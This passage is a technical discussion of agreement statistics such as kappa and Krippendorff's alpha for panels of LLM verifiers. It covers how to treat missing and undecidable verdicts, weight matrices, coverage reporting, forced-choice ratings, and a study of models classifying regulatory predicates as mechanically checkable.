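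Measured agreement can depend on why verdicts are missing. Suppose two verifiers judge 1,000 items, of which 200 are sensitive, and passes and fails are equally common. With no verdicts missing, they would agree on 95% of the ordinary items and 60% of the sensitive ones, so overall agreement would be 88% and kappa 0.76. If one verifier refuses half of the sensitive items, regardless of what its verdict would have been, agreement on the 900 items with two verdicts is 91% and kappa is 0.82.

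If the operator has tagged the sensitive items, they can easily correct the error by weighting the two groups' agreement rates, still 95% and 60%, by their shares of the full batch, which gives 88% again. Without the tag, the operator sees only the 91%. If the verifier refuses all 200 sensitive items, the tag doesn't help, because no pairs of verdicts remain in that group. Kappa on the remaining items is then 0.90.

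### The gap on claim 10

The simplest treatment is to delete every item that lacks a verdict from any verifier, which is called listwise deletion. De Raadt (2020), in *Comparison studies on agreement coefficients with emphasis on missing data*, examined 56 articles from the first results of a Google Scholar search on kappa and missing data. The missing values were ratings in 20 of these articles, and 14 of those 20 used listwise deletion without explaining why. The articles are not a representative sample, but the lack of explanation resembles what Rao and Callison-Burch found in papers on LLM judges.

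Deleting every item with a missing rating discards more data as the panel grows. If each verifier independently misses 10% of the items, 81% of items have complete ratings with two verifiers, 66% with four and 28% with twelve.

Alpha instead keeps every verdict that has at least one other verdict on the same item to pair with. On an item with m verdicts, each verdict has m − 1 partners, so alpha gives each of its pairs a weight of 1/(m − 1). Every verdict then counts once in total, however many partners it has. The observed agreement is

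Pₒ = (1/n) × Σ [p(p − 1) + f(f − 1) + u(u − 1)] / (m − 1),

where the sum runs over items, p, f and u are an item's passes, fails and undecidable verdicts, and n is the number of verdicts that have a partner. A claim with four passes contributes 12/3 = 4, the maximum for four verdicts. Claim 10, with two passes and a fail, contributes 2/2 = 1 out of a possible 3. The ten contributions add up to 28.33, and dividing by 39 gives 0.726.

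When an item has only one verdict, that verdict doesn't count toward alpha, not even toward the label rates used to calculate expected agreement. This is rare in a panel of four. If each verifier independently misses 10% of items, fewer than 0.4% of items will have only one verdict or none.

Gwet's treatment counts these lone verdicts towards expected agreement, but not observed agreement, because they show how often a verifier uses each label. For two verifiers, the formula for expected agreement is the same as in Cohen's kappa, except that each verifier's label rates come from all its verdicts, including those on items the other verifier missed.

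None of the ten claims has just one verdict, but suppose that on an eleventh, three verifiers timed out and the fourth returned a fail. Alpha would exclude this claim and stay at 0.43. With Gwet's treatment, the estimated share of fails would rise from 0.21 to 0.28, expected agreement would fall from 0.53 to 0.48, and Fleiss' kappa would rise from 0.39 to 0.45. In a large batch, one lone verdict hardly changes the results, and many of them can make the estimated label rates more precise. But if verifiers time out mostly on faulty items, the items with lone verdicts are not typical of the batch, and observed agreement leaves them out.

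*Kappa Coefficients for Missing Data* (De Raadt, Warrens and colleagues, 2019) reports that the 2012 and 2014 editions of Gwet's handbook print the wrong formula for the expected agreement in this treatment. The error made kappa substantially too high in many of the paper's simulations. The correct formula is on the handbook's website.

A fourth option is to treat "missing" as one more label. A gap then counts as disagreeing with every real verdict on the item and agreeing with any other gap. The remaining option is imputation, which fills the gap with a plausible verdict.

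The following table shows alpha for the whole set under each of these treatments of claim 10, with undecidable verdicts kept as a separate label.

| Treatment of the missing verdict | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the three verdicts that exist | 0.726 | 0.520 | 0.431 |
| Fill the gap with a pass | 0.733 | 0.528 | 0.435 |
| Fill the gap with a fail | 0.717 | 0.504 | 0.429 |
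| Fill the gap with an undecidable verdict | 0.700 | 0.499 | 0.402 |
| Count "missing" as a fourth label | 0.700 | 0.494 | 0.408 |
| Delete the claim | 0.759 | 0.519 | 0.499 |

Alpha would have been between 0.40 and 0.43 whatever the fourth verifier had answered on claim 10. Deleting the claim gives 0.50, which no answer could have produced. Deletion raises alpha because it removes the disagreement among the other three verifiers, two of which passed the claim and one of which failed it. Any answer from the fourth would have left that disagreement in the data. If the timeout had been on claim 1, which the other verifiers all passed, deletion would have removed agreement and lowered alpha instead.

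### Best and worst cases

Computing the coefficient with each possible verdict in place of the missing one gives bounds that require no assumption about why the verdict is missing. These bounds are therefore the natural choice when the cause is unknown. For example, if a team requires an alpha of at least 0.60, the ten claims fall short whichever verdict is filled in, so the team can decide without knowing what caused the timeout.

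With few gaps, a program can quickly try every way of filling them. Ten gaps and three labels give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. A hundred gaps give far too many to try, but the bounds on observed agreement are still easy to find. Filling each gap with the most common verdict on its item gives the maximum, and using the least common verdict gives the minimum. These fills also give a good first guess for alpha's bounds, but not always the exact values, because each fill also changes the expected agreement.

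The bounds widen quickly as more verdicts go missing. Suppose two verifiers have a true kappa of 0.80, use two labels equally often, and each miss 10% of items at random. On average, 81 of 100 items have both verdicts, and about 73 of those pairs match. Agreement would be 73% and kappa 0.46 if every incomplete item were a mismatch, or 92% and 0.84 if every one were a match. With 30% missing per verifier, kappa could be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.90.

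A wide range is still useful because it shows that any narrower figure depends on an assumption about the missing verdicts. The team can then defend that assumption or recover some of the verdicts. The bounds also do not account for sampling error, which can be large in a batch of ten claims even when the range is narrow.

### Simulations with two raters

When too many ratings are missing to give useful bounds, it helps to know which treatments of missing ratings come close to the right value on average. In a 2019 paper, De Raadt and her co-authors used simulations to test three treatments. They started from complete tables of 100 items judged by two raters, with two or three labels and a kappa of about 0.80 or 0.40. They removed 5% to 30% of the ratings, from both raters or from only one, and compared the resulting kappa with the original, repeating this 10,000 times for each condition.

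In one version, every rating was equally likely to be missing. In the other, only ratings in the first category could be missing, as if a verifier's calls failed only when it was about to return a pass.

The table below gives the average error in the kappa estimate when two raters use two labels, both have missing ratings, and the true kappa is 0.80. A negative value means the estimate was too low.

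| Ratings at risk | Chance of loss | "Missing" as a label | Deletion | Gwet's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | −0.244 | −0.001 | 0.000 |
| All | 30% | −0.505 | −0.002 | 0.001 |
| First category only | 10% | −0.132 | −0.001 | 0.001 |
| First category only | 30% | −0.277 | −0.011 | 0.005 |

The errors in the third column are large because a missing rating is counted as a category of its own. When each rater has 30% of ratings missing at random, both raters answer on 49% of items and agree on 90% of those. Both ratings are missing on another 9% of items, which also counts as agreement. The observed agreement is therefore 0.49 × 0.90 + 0.09 = 0.53. The expected agreement is 0.35² + 0.35² + 0.30² = 0.335, so kappa is 0.29 instead of 0.80. Kappa now mostly measures whether the two raters' missing ratings fall on the same items, which happens only by chance.

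De Raadt and colleagues advise against treating missing ratings as a category of their own, and their evidence is convincing when raters lose ratings independently. They found that this treatment lowered kappa in every condition, but that result depends on the gaps being independent. Two AI verifiers that use the same provider can fail together. Suppose an outage removes both verdicts on the same 30% of items, and each verifier decides the rest by coin toss without reading them. The verifiers match on half of the remaining 70%, and the shared gaps also count as matches, so the observed agreement is 0.65. Kappa is then 0.47, even though the verdicts are random.

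The results for deletion and Gwet's kappa need more caution because individual estimates can be inaccurate even when the average error is near zero. With 30% of ratings missing at random, the typical error on a single batch of 100 items was about 0.06 in either direction when the true kappa was 0.80, and about 0.09 when it was 0.40.

The non-random losses were also mild. The largest average error for deletion in the two-label tables was 0.06, which occurred when one rater used the first category for 73% of items and the other for 40%. All their disagreements were items that only the first rater had put in that category. Removing 30% of that rater's first-category ratings therefore removed disagreements but left much of the agreement untouched, and kappa rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The simulations did not include a verifier that refuses specifically on disputed items, which could cause a much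 larger error.

The restriction to two raters matters even more for panels. De Raadt and colleagues recommend deleting incomplete items because this works about as well as Gwet's kappa and is easier to compute. With two raters, an incomplete item has at most one rating, so deleting it loses no observed agreement or disagreement. With four verifiers, deleting an incomplete item can discard three verdicts and all the disagreements among them, as on claim 10. For panels, a better default is to use all verdicts from items with at least two.

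That default still gives disputed items too little weight if verifiers tend not to return verdicts on them. An item missing two of its four verdicts counts half as much as a complete one, so alpha can be too high even though no item is dropped.

### Filling gaps from the other ratings

Imputation can in principle do better because it uses what the operator knows about the items. In multiple imputation, the usual method, the analyst fills each gap several times with different plausible values, calculates the coefficient for each completed table and averages the results. The variation among these coefficients shows how much uncertainty the gaps add. Filling each gap once with the panel's majority verdict is a poor substitute because it assumes the missing verifier would have agreed with the majority.

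Warrens and colleagues tested predictive mean matching, a form of multiple imputation, for use with weighted kappa. Weighted kappa is a version of kappa for ordered scales that gives partial credit when raters nearly agree. In the form they used, raters one step apart on a three-point scale get 75% of the credit for a full match, and raters at opposite ends get none. Weighted kappa suits verifiers that return grades rather than pass or fail.

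Predictive mean matching starts with a linear regression that predicts one rater's score from the other rater's score and any additional recorded information. To reflect the regression's uncertainty, the method randomly draws several versions of its coefficients. For each missing score, it finds scored items whose predictions are close to the prediction for the missing score, picks one at random, and copies its actual score. Warrens and colleagues did this five times for each data set and averaged the resulting weighted kappa values.

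The simulations compared the method with deletion and a weighted version of Gwet's kappa. Each condition had 100 items, three or four categories, a true kappa of 0.80 or 0.60, and 5,000 runs. To make ratings missing at random, the simulations divided the items into two recorded groups. Raters agreed less on items in the second group, and their ratings of those items were more likely to be missing.

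When ratings were missing at random, predictive mean matching had the smallest average error in every condition, between −0.002 and 0.015. Deletion overstated kappa by 0.018 to 0.028, and Gwet's version overstated it by 0.021 to 0.030. According to the paper's abstract, predictive mean matching had the least bias "in all cases", but that is true only for ratings missing at random. When ratings were missing completely at random, all three methods were nearly unbiased, and the results for ratings missing not at random were mixed. Predictive mean matching could also be less precise. In one four-category table with 30% of ratings missing at random, its typical error was 0.10, compared with 0.09 for the other two methods.

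The simulations probably understate the error that deletion can cause. In the design as described, a loss of 30% overall meant 15% in the first group and 45% in the second. At these rates, deletion should overstate kappa by about 0.08 for the first three-category table, where the true kappa is 0.80, because the items on which raters agreed less make up only 30% of the complete pairs instead of half. The published error is 0.026, which fits losses of about 25% and 35%, so the simulated groups seem to have differed much less than described. If so, a method that uses the group label could have a considerably larger advantage than the published 0.01 to 0.03.

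Predictive mean matching relies on a regression that needs labels that can be treated as numbers, so it does not suit pass, fail and undecidable verdicts. For unordered labels, de Raadt tested imputation based on multinomial logistic regression, which estimates the probability of each label and draws a label from those probabilities. This method performed about as well as deletion. When ratings were missing at random, both did better than hot-deck imputation, which copies the label of a similar item.

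Imputation's small gain in these simulations is unsurprising. With two raters, the main evidence about a missing label is the other rater's label, and the relationship between the two must be estimated from the same complete pairs that deletion keeps. A panel provides more evidence, because the other verifiers' verdicts and the item's length and topic can all help predict the missing verdict. A larger gain for panels is therefore plausible, but none of these simulations tested it, since none included more than two raters.

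### When a failed call counts as a verdict

Many pipelines never record a missing rating because a software rule turns each failed call into a verdict. In effect, this imputes the same value every time. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used such a rule in a study of AI scribes, programs that draft a doctor's notes from a consultation.

One study collected 565 notes from three commercial scribes and used an LLM to search them for possible errors. Two models from different families then reviewed 5,898 candidate errors, with instructions to refute each one if they could defend doing so. A candidate counted as an error if both models upheld it. If they split, a third model decided. A failed or unreadable reply counted as a refutation.

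Under this rule, a failed call can decide what happens to a candidate. Suppose the first model refutes the candidate and the second would have upheld it, but the second call fails. The software records two refutations and drops the candidate, which would have gone to the third model if the call had worked. If the first model upholds the candidate and the second call fails, the software records a split and the third model decides. Fox and colleagues present this as an advantage over their earlier panel of three, which silently counted a failed reply as a vote against the candidate. But the advantage exists only when the model that replied upheld the candidate.

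The rule hardly affected the result, because only one of the 11,796 replies defaulted. The panel confirmed 618 errors, 423 of them unanimously and 195 through the third model. If 5% of replies had failed at random, the software would have dropped about ten of those 195 without consulting the third model. It would also have sent about 40 of the 423 unanimous cases to the third model, which upheld only 24% of the cases where the first two models actually disagreed.

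Whether such a default is cautious depends on how the verdict will be used. Here each failed call counts as refuting a candidate error in the note, which favours the scribe. That suits a study meant to report only well-supported errors, but it would be the wrong choice for a hospital that uses the same panel to catch mistakes before a doctor signs the note.

The usual statistics may not reveal that failed replies are being recorded as refutations by default. The two models agreed on 86.2% of candidates, with a kappa of 0.44, and refuted 91% and 81% of the candidates they were given. If a tenth of each model's replies had failed at random and been recorded as refutations, raw agreement would still have been about 86%, because most of the default verdicts would have matched a real refutation. Kappa would have fallen to about 0.39, and a reader would probably have blamed the models' judgement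 for the lower value. Fox and colleagues published the count of defaulted replies, which rules out defaults as an explanation for their own figures.

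## Undecidable verdicts

How much an analyst can learn about an item from an undecidable verdict depends on why the verifier returned it. The way the analyst counts these verdicts also matters more than it does for a single timeout. On the ten claims, with four undecidable verdicts, Krippendorff's alpha can range from 0.37 to 0.49.

### Reasons for an undecidable verdict

A verifier may have too little evidence to reach a verdict. If a claim gives the year a regulator approved a drug, but the supplied documents cover only the drug's trials, a careful verifier can't mark the claim pass or fail. It could settle the claim if the operator added the approval notice.

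A verdict may be undecidable because the criterion has several fair readings. For example, a 300-word summary of a long report is concise by one standard but not by another. More documents won't resolve this, so someone has to rewrite the criterion. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two sources of this problem. An instruction is ambiguous if it gives too little context to infer what the speaker meant, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype".

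Finally, a verifier may lack the ability or tools to decide, as when a model can't follow a proof or can't run the code it is judging. An undecidable verdict of this kind describes the verifier more than the item, because a stronger model, or the same model with better tools, might settle the question.

Two raters can therefore give the same label for different reasons. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that an LLM judge typically abstains because the submission lacks evidence, while a human annotator typically abstains because the criterion is ambiguous for that item. They offer no data for this, but if they are right, a high rate of shared abstentions between judges and annotators would be weaker evidence of agreement than it appears.

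An operator can ask each verifier to return a short reason code with its verdict. This takes little extra effort, but the codes need some checking because a model that can't follow a proof may report that the proof is incomplete.

### Why undecidable is a category and a blank is not

The simulations of missing data showed that counting a missing verdict as its own label distorts kappa. Undecidable verdicts can be counted as a label without this distortion, because two verifiers that both return "undecidable" agree about the item. Three of the four verifiers returned "undecidable" on claim 9, which is probably the most useful information the panel produced about that claim. Treating those verdicts as missing would leave only one verdict, a pass.

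The argument is weaker when the verifiers lack the means to answer the question. Two models without web access may both return undecidable on every item that needs a search, but their agreement would only show that neither can search. A team that wants to know whether the items themselves can be settled can reasonably count these verdicts as missing ratings. However, the ratings would not be missing at random, because they would all be for items that need a search.

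### Three treatments of 100 items

Rao and Callison-Burch describe three common ways to treat undecidable verdicts: exclude them, recode them as fails, or keep them as a third class. They argue that each treatment estimates a different quantity, so the choice is not a matter of data cleaning.

| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Judge: undecidable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator: pass | 30 | 10 | 5 | 45 |
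| Annotator: fail | 10 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| Annotator: undecidable | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 45 | 35 | 20 | 100 |

The three treatments give these results, where accuracy is the share of items on which the judge matches the annotator:

| Treatment | Items used | Accuracy | Kappa | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude | 70 | 0.714 | 0.417 | When both choose pass or fail, how often do they match? |
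| Recode as fail | 100 | 0.700 | 0.394 | How often do they agree on whether an item clearly passes? |
| Third class | 100 | 0.600 | 0.370 | How often do they return the same one of three verdicts? |

The paper prints the first kappa as 0.416, but its counts give 0.417.

Excluding undecidable verdicts removes 30 items. Both raters answered undecidable on ten of them, and only one did on the other 20. The figure of 0.714 is correct for the remaining 70. Extending it to the whole batch assumes that each undecidable verdict stands for a pass or fail that the rater would have given if forced to choose, and that these forced verdicts would match as often as the verdicts on the 70 items. The second assumption is doubtful if raters abstain mainly on hard items. When there is no evidence at all, a forced verdict would be little more than a guess.

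Rao and Callison-Burch calculate the share of items kept after exclusion by multiplying the two raters' rates of choosing pass or fail. Here that gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, or 64 items, but the table has 70. The calculation is right only if the raters abstain independently. In this example they often abstain on the same items, so it is safer to count the items kept.

Recoding undecidable verdicts as fails suits a team that accepts only clear passes, because the team would reject the item either way. But it erases the distinction between undecidable and fail that the third option was meant to record. The effect also depends on how the criterion is worded. Recoding an undecidable verdict as "not met" is cautious for the criterion "states a safe dose", but for "recommends a dangerous dose" it passes a response that may be dangerous.

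The third class keeps every verdict but treats all mismatches alike, so a mismatch between pass and fail counts the same as one between pass and undecidable.

### The ten claims again

Among the ten claims, claim 8 has one undecidable verdict out of four, and claim 9 has three. The table below shows alpha under six ways of treating undecidable verdicts.

| Treatment of undecidable verdicts | Verdicts used | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Alpha |
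|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep as a third class | 39 | 0.726 | 0.520 | 0.43 |
| Treat as missing | 34 | 0.804 | 0.629 | 0.47 |
| Drop every claim that has one | 31 | 0.785 | 0.604 | 0.46 |
| Recode as fail | 39 | 0.726 | 0.563 | 0.37 |
| Recode as pass | 39 | 0.829 | 0.665 | 0.49 |
| Place midway between pass and fail | 39 | 0.803 | 0.661 | 0.42 |

If the analyst treats undecidable verdicts as missing, claim 8 becomes a unanimous pass, and claim 9 is excluded because its single pass has no other verdict to pair with. The calculation therefore uses 34 of the 35 pass or fail verdicts. The resulting alpha of 0.47 is a fair measure of how well the verifiers agree when they choose pass or fail, but it would be misleading as a summary of the whole batch because it leaves out a claim that most of the panel could not settle.

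Recoding undecidable verdicts as fail creates no new matches, because no claim has both a fail and an undecidable verdict, so the observed agreement stays the same. The expected agreement rises, since two labels match by chance more often than three, and this lowers alpha to 0.37. Recoding them as pass makes claims 8 and 9 unanimous and raises alpha to 0.49.

### Weight matrices

The midway treatment gives partial credit for some mismatches. To calculate it, the analyst needs a weight matrix, which is a table that states the cost of each possible pair of verdicts. If fail is 0, undecidable is ½ and pass is 1, and the cost of a mismatch is the squared distance between the two numbers, the matrix is:

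| | Pass | Undecidable | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Undecidable | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Fail | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

Alpha is then 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the average cost of the pairs of verdicts on the same item and Dₑ is the average cost of pairs drawn from the whole pool. For the ten claims, the pass–fail pairs on claims 5, 6 and 10 contribute 6.67 in total, with each pair weighted by 1/(m − 1) as before, where m is the number of verdicts on the claim. Claims 8 and 9 contribute 0.5 each, so Dₒ = 7.67/39 = 0.197. The pool has 27 passes, eight fails and four undecidable verdicts, so

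Dₑ = 2 × (27 × 8 × 1 + 27 × 4 × 0.25 + 8 × 4 × 0.25) / (39 × 38) = 0.339,

and alpha is 1 − 0.197/0.339 = 0.42.

The third class and the two recodings can also be written as weight matrices. With a third class, every mismatch has a weight of 1. Recoding as fail gives mismatches between fail and undecidable a weight of 0 and those between pass and undecidable a weight of 1. Exclusion can't be written as a weight matrix because it removes verdicts instead of changing the weights of mismatches. If mismatches with undecidable verdicts have a weight of 0 but the verdicts stay in the table, alpha for the ten claims is 0.41, compared with 0.47 when the verdicts are treated as missing.

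If undecidable is equally distant from pass and fail, the size of that distance has little effect on alpha for the ten claims. Alpha is 0.41 at a distance of 0, 0.42 at 0.25 and 0.43 at 1. Pass–fail mismatches occur 59% as often as expected by chance, and mismatches involving an undecidable verdict occur 54% as often, so alpha changes little however the two are weighted.

This effect can reverse a comparison between pairs of verifiers in other data. Suppose one pair judges 100 items and never returns undecidable. Each verifier passes half the items, and they conflict on 20 of them. In another pair, one verifier passes 50 items and fails 50. Its partner returns undecidable on 15 of those passes and 15 of those fails, and gives the same verdict on the other 70 items. The table shows kappa for both pairs.

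| Pair of verifiers | Mismatches | Kappa if all mismatches cost 1 | Kappa with undecidable midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pass or fail | 20 conflicts | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| One often returns undecidable | 30, none of them conflicts | 0.54 | 0.82 |

Without a stated weight matrix, a reader can't tell which pair agrees more closely. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that no single coefficient is defensible for three classes unless the paper gives its weights. They recommend publishing each judge's three-by-three table of counts so that readers can apply their own weights. For a panel without reference labels, the equivalent is one table for each pair of verifiers, or six tables for a panel of four.

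### Does undecidable lie between pass and fail?

Placing undecidable midway between pass and fail assumes that a verifier's verdict moves from pass through undecidable to fail as an item gets worse. This is most plausible when the criterion has several readings, because an item that passes on one reading and fails on another shares something with both clear passes and clear fails.

Placing an undecidable verdict midway between pass and fail is less convincing when the verifier lacks evidence. Missing evidence doesn't make the item equally likely to pass or fail. If most items in a batch are sound, a verifier that knew nothing about a particular item should think it probably sound. A verifier's inability to check an item is not a reason to place its verdict anywhere on that scale.

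If undecidable lies between pass and fail, a team should find it often in its own data on items where the panel splits between those two labels. The ten claims show the opposite pattern. Claims 5, 6 and 10 have both passes and fails but no undecidable verdict, and claims 8 and 9 have no fails. Ten invented claims can't establish anything, but the same pattern in a real batch would count against treating undecidable as midway between pass and fail.

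The default should therefore be to treat undecidable as a third class and weight every mismatch equally. A team's reason to depart from this default will usually come from how it uses the verdicts. If a team rejects items marked either fail or undecidable, a mismatch between those two verdicts doesn't affect the outcome, but a mismatch between pass and undecidable does. That team would recode undecidable as fail, which doesn't require assuming where undecidable lies relative to pass and fail.

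### Figures to report beside the coefficient

An agreement coefficient is hard to interpret without knowing how often the verifiers abstained, however undecidable verdicts are treated. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that a kappa of 0.7 from a sample with 40% abstentions is not comparable with the same kappa from a sample with 5%.

Coverage is the share of verdicts or items that remains after setting aside undecidable and missing verdicts, and a report should state which it counts. Of the 40 verdicts requested on the ten claims, 35 are passes or fails, so coverage by verdict is 88%. Coverage by item is 70% if an item counts only when every verifier returned a pass or fail, and 90% if two such verdicts are enough.

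Selective accuracy is accuracy on the covered items, and calculating it requires reference labels. It should be reported with coverage because a verifier can raise it by abstaining more. Suppose a verifier answers all 100 items and gets 85 right, including 28 of the 40 hardest. If it returned undecidable on those 40 instead, it would get 57 of the remaining 60 right, and its selective accuracy would rise from 85% to 95% without any improvement in its judgement.

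The reference labels can be undecidable too. In the 100-item table, the judge chose pass or fail on 80 items, including ten that the annotator could not settle, and matched the annotator on 50. If "undecidable" was the right answer on those ten, the judge got them wrong, and its selective accuracy is 50/80, or 63%. If they are left out, it is 50/70, or 71%.

Each verifier's undecidable rate shows whether abstentions come from the whole panel or from one verifier. In the assignment used earlier for Conger's kappa, verifier A returned undecidable on two claims, B and C on one each, and D on none. Rao and Callison-Burch add that a change in the abstention rate is often the first visible sign that a prompt has become unstable or that the incoming items have changed. They cite no measurements for this, but the rate takes almost no effort to monitor.

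### Agreement on the undecidable category

A panel can agree well on passes and fails while hardly ever agreeing on what is undecidable. Category-specific agreement measures this directly. If u of the m verdicts on an item are undecidable, then

agreement on undecidable = Σ [u(u − 1) / (m − 1)] / Σ u,

where both sums run over items with at least two verdicts. The result is the probability that, if one verifier returns undecidable, another verifier chosen at random on the same item does so too. The formulas for pass and fail have the same form.

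Of the ten claims, claim 8 has one undecidable verdict with no match, so it adds 0 to the numerator. Claim 9 has three, each matching two of the other three verdicts on that claim, so it adds 3 × 2/3 = 2. With four undecidable verdicts in total, agreement on this label is 2/4 = 0.50. The table compares this with agreement on the other labels. The chance level is the share of the other 38 verdicts that carry the same label.

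| Label | Verdicts | Agreement | Chance level | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 27 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Fail | 8 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| Undecidable | 4 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.46 |

Passes have the highest raw agreement but the lowest corrected agreement, because a random verdict would match a pass about two times in three.

The corrected value for each label is the alpha that results from merging the other two labels. Merging fail and undecidable is the same as recoding undecidable as fail, which is why 0.37 appears in both tables. Recoding undecidable as pass likewise gives 0.49. A team that recodes undecidable as fail therefore reports only how consistently its panel separates passes from everything else. The three-class alpha of 0.43 is a weighted average of the three corrected values.

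For two raters, the formula reduces to twice the number of items both put in the category, divided by the sum of the two raters' totals for it. In the 100-item table, agreement on undecidable is 2 × 10 / (20 + 20) = 0.50, compared with 0.20 expected by chance. Agreement on passes is 60/90 = 0.67, which is also the F1 score common in machine learning. For every table, the F1 score for passes is the same whether undecidable verdicts are a third class or recoded as fails, because the recoding changes neither the number of shared passes nor either rater's total number of passes. Rao and Callison-Burch observe that the scores are the same but call this a coincidence.

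Category-specific agreement is unstable when the category is rare. If one of the three verifiers that found claim 9 undecidable had passed it instead, agreement on the undecidable category would have dropped from 0.50 to 0.22. The number of verdicts in the category therefore belongs beside the agreement figure.

### When raters must choose one answer

None of these statistics can be calculated if the prompt offers only pass and fail. Verifiers that would have returned undecidable then have to choose one of the two. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that forcing this choice can lead an evaluator to select the wrong judge. They call an item indeterminate when a rater could reasonably give it more than one rating, for instance because the criterion has several valid interpretations.

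Forced choice and response sets are two ways of collecting ratings. Under forced choice, each rater selects one option. With response sets, each rater selects every option they consider reasonable, so a rater who could defend both "yes" and "no" marks both.

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), models how response-set ratings turn into forced-choice ratings. It starts from the response sets that raters would consistently endorse if they worked carefully. Lapses of attention change some of these sets. Forced choice then reduces each set to a single option, so a rater who considers both options reasonable has to break the tie. People and LLMs may break ties differently, so they can give different answers even when they hold the same views. They can also give the same answers while holding different views.

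In an invented example of how this affects validation, human raters and two LLM judges, sampled repeatedly, assess whether a comment is toxic. When the human raters find both answers reasonable, they choose "toxic" a quarter of the time, and Judge X does so three quarters of the time.

| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | "Toxic" under forced choice | "Toxic" in response set |
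|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 30% | 30% | 40% | 40% | 70% |
| Judge X | 30% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| Judge Y | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 40% |

Forced choice favours Judge Y, whose 40% matches the human raters exactly, but Judge X has the same response sets as the human raters. A content filter that removes any comment at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic would remove this one based on the responses of the human raters or Judge X, but keep it based on Judge Y's.

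Guerdan and colleagues evaluate judges with the usual agreement statistics, such as Cohen's kappa, and on two practical tasks. For content filtering, they measure how often the judge's ratings and the human ratings lead to the same decision to allow or suppress an item. For estimating how common a property is, they take the share of items that the judge places above a chosen cutoff and subtract the share that human raters place above it.

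The published study covered 11 rating tasks and nine commercial LLMs. Judges selected by standard forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with response sets, though the loss on a typical task may be much smaller. The gap was 34% in the earlier version, which used five LLMs and one data set of comments rated for toxicity. The framework takes the distribution of response sets as its target, so the result matters most to people who accept response sets as the better record of what raters think.

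The model assumes that all raters break ties in the same way on any given item. This is a strong simplification, because strict raters might well lean towards "toxic" when in doubt and lenient raters towards "not toxic". The model's central mathematical result also assumes that raters make no errors. Even then, an analyst can recover the response sets from forced-choice ratings only if there is an option for every possible set. For a yes-or-no question, adding "maybe" is enough, as long as raters always use it when both answers are reasonable.

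An undecidable option can do the same for pass and fail, but only if the prompt reserves it for cases where both answers are reasonable. If verifiers also use it when evidence is missing or they can't do the task, the analyst can't tell these cases apart. A reason code on each undecidable verdict would solve this. Most existing collections of human ratings lack the option, so a team that wants to validate its verifiers this way will probably have to collect new ratings.

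### Can models tell which rules a program could check?

*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) used a forced choice of this kind to test whether models agree about what a program can check exactly. For example, a program can check whether an AI agent in a bank follows the rule "logs are retained for twenty-four months" by comparing dates, but "the disclosure is adequate" needs judgement. Rhodes calls the first kind of rule decidable. This is a different sense from the one in "undecidable verdict", because a verifier may easily pass or fail an item under a rule that needs judgement.

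Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B each labelled 832 predicates as decidable or as needing judgement, under instructions not to hedge. A predicate is a single condition that a rule imposes. Of the 832, 175 came from the EU AI Act, 56 from guidance by FINRA, which regulates US brokers, 73 from the rules of a deployed credit agent, and 328 from a synthetic set. The other 200 came from two benchmarks and served as clear cases.

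Kappa between pairs of models was 0.92 to 0.99 on the clear cases and 0.20 to 0.50 on the EU and FINRA predicates. Rhodes also reports how many predicates were contested, meaning the models were not unanimous.

| Source | Predicates | Contested, three models | Contested, four models | Four models, stricter rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 175 | 54% | 65% | 34% |
| FINRA | 56 | 43% | 52% | 32% |
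| Synthetic | 328 | 16% | 23% | 11% |
| Credit agent | 73 | 22% | 33% | 33% |

The pooled contested rate was 31% with three models and 39% with four. These figures match the first three rows combined, without the credit agent's rules. More than half of the predicates in those rows are synthetic, and the rates for real regulation are much higher. Adding a model can break unanimity but never restore it, so the rise from 31% to 39% doesn't show that the fourth model disagreed unusually often. Contested rates are comparable only between panels of the same size.

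Much of the disagreement was about how strictly to judge decidability. Of the 231 EU and FINRA predicates, GPT-4o called 41 decidable and Llama called 145, including all but two of GPT-4o's. Their kappa was 0.20, and it would have been only 0.23 if Llama's set had included all 41, because the two models used the labels at such different rates. The order was reversed on the credit agent's rules, so a team could not have picked the more cautious model in advance. There, GPT-4o called 62 of 73 decidable and Llama called 48, all but one of which were among GPT-4o's 62.

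Rhodes then tested whether clearer instructions would help, using a stricter rubric that added a four-step procedure, five rules for borderline cases and eight worked examples. The stricter rubric raised kappa on the regulatory predicates to between 0.55 and 0.69 and made 71 contested predicates unanimous. The new consensus was correct on 41 of these (57.7%), compared with 35 (49.3%) for the models' earlier majority vote. But a rule that labelled everything decidable would have scored 74.6%.

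In 29 of its 30 errors, the new consensus labelled a mechanically checkable predicate as needing judgement. The models seem to have agreed largely by defaulting to the same cautious answer. When Rhodes replaced the eight examples with eight equally correct ones, the consensus was 75.9% accurate, on a partly different set of predicates. Higher agreement after a rubric change is therefore not enough to show that the verdicts have improved.

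Another LLM supplied the reference labels for the regulatory predicates, which weakens the accuracy figures. Rhodes repeated the basic comparison on 53 whole FINRA rules that a human annotator had sorted. Kappa was again low, at 0.34 to 0.48, but all four models leaned towards judgement, whereas on the smaller predicates two had leaned towards it and two away from it. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 date from 2024, so newer models may sort rules and predicates differently.

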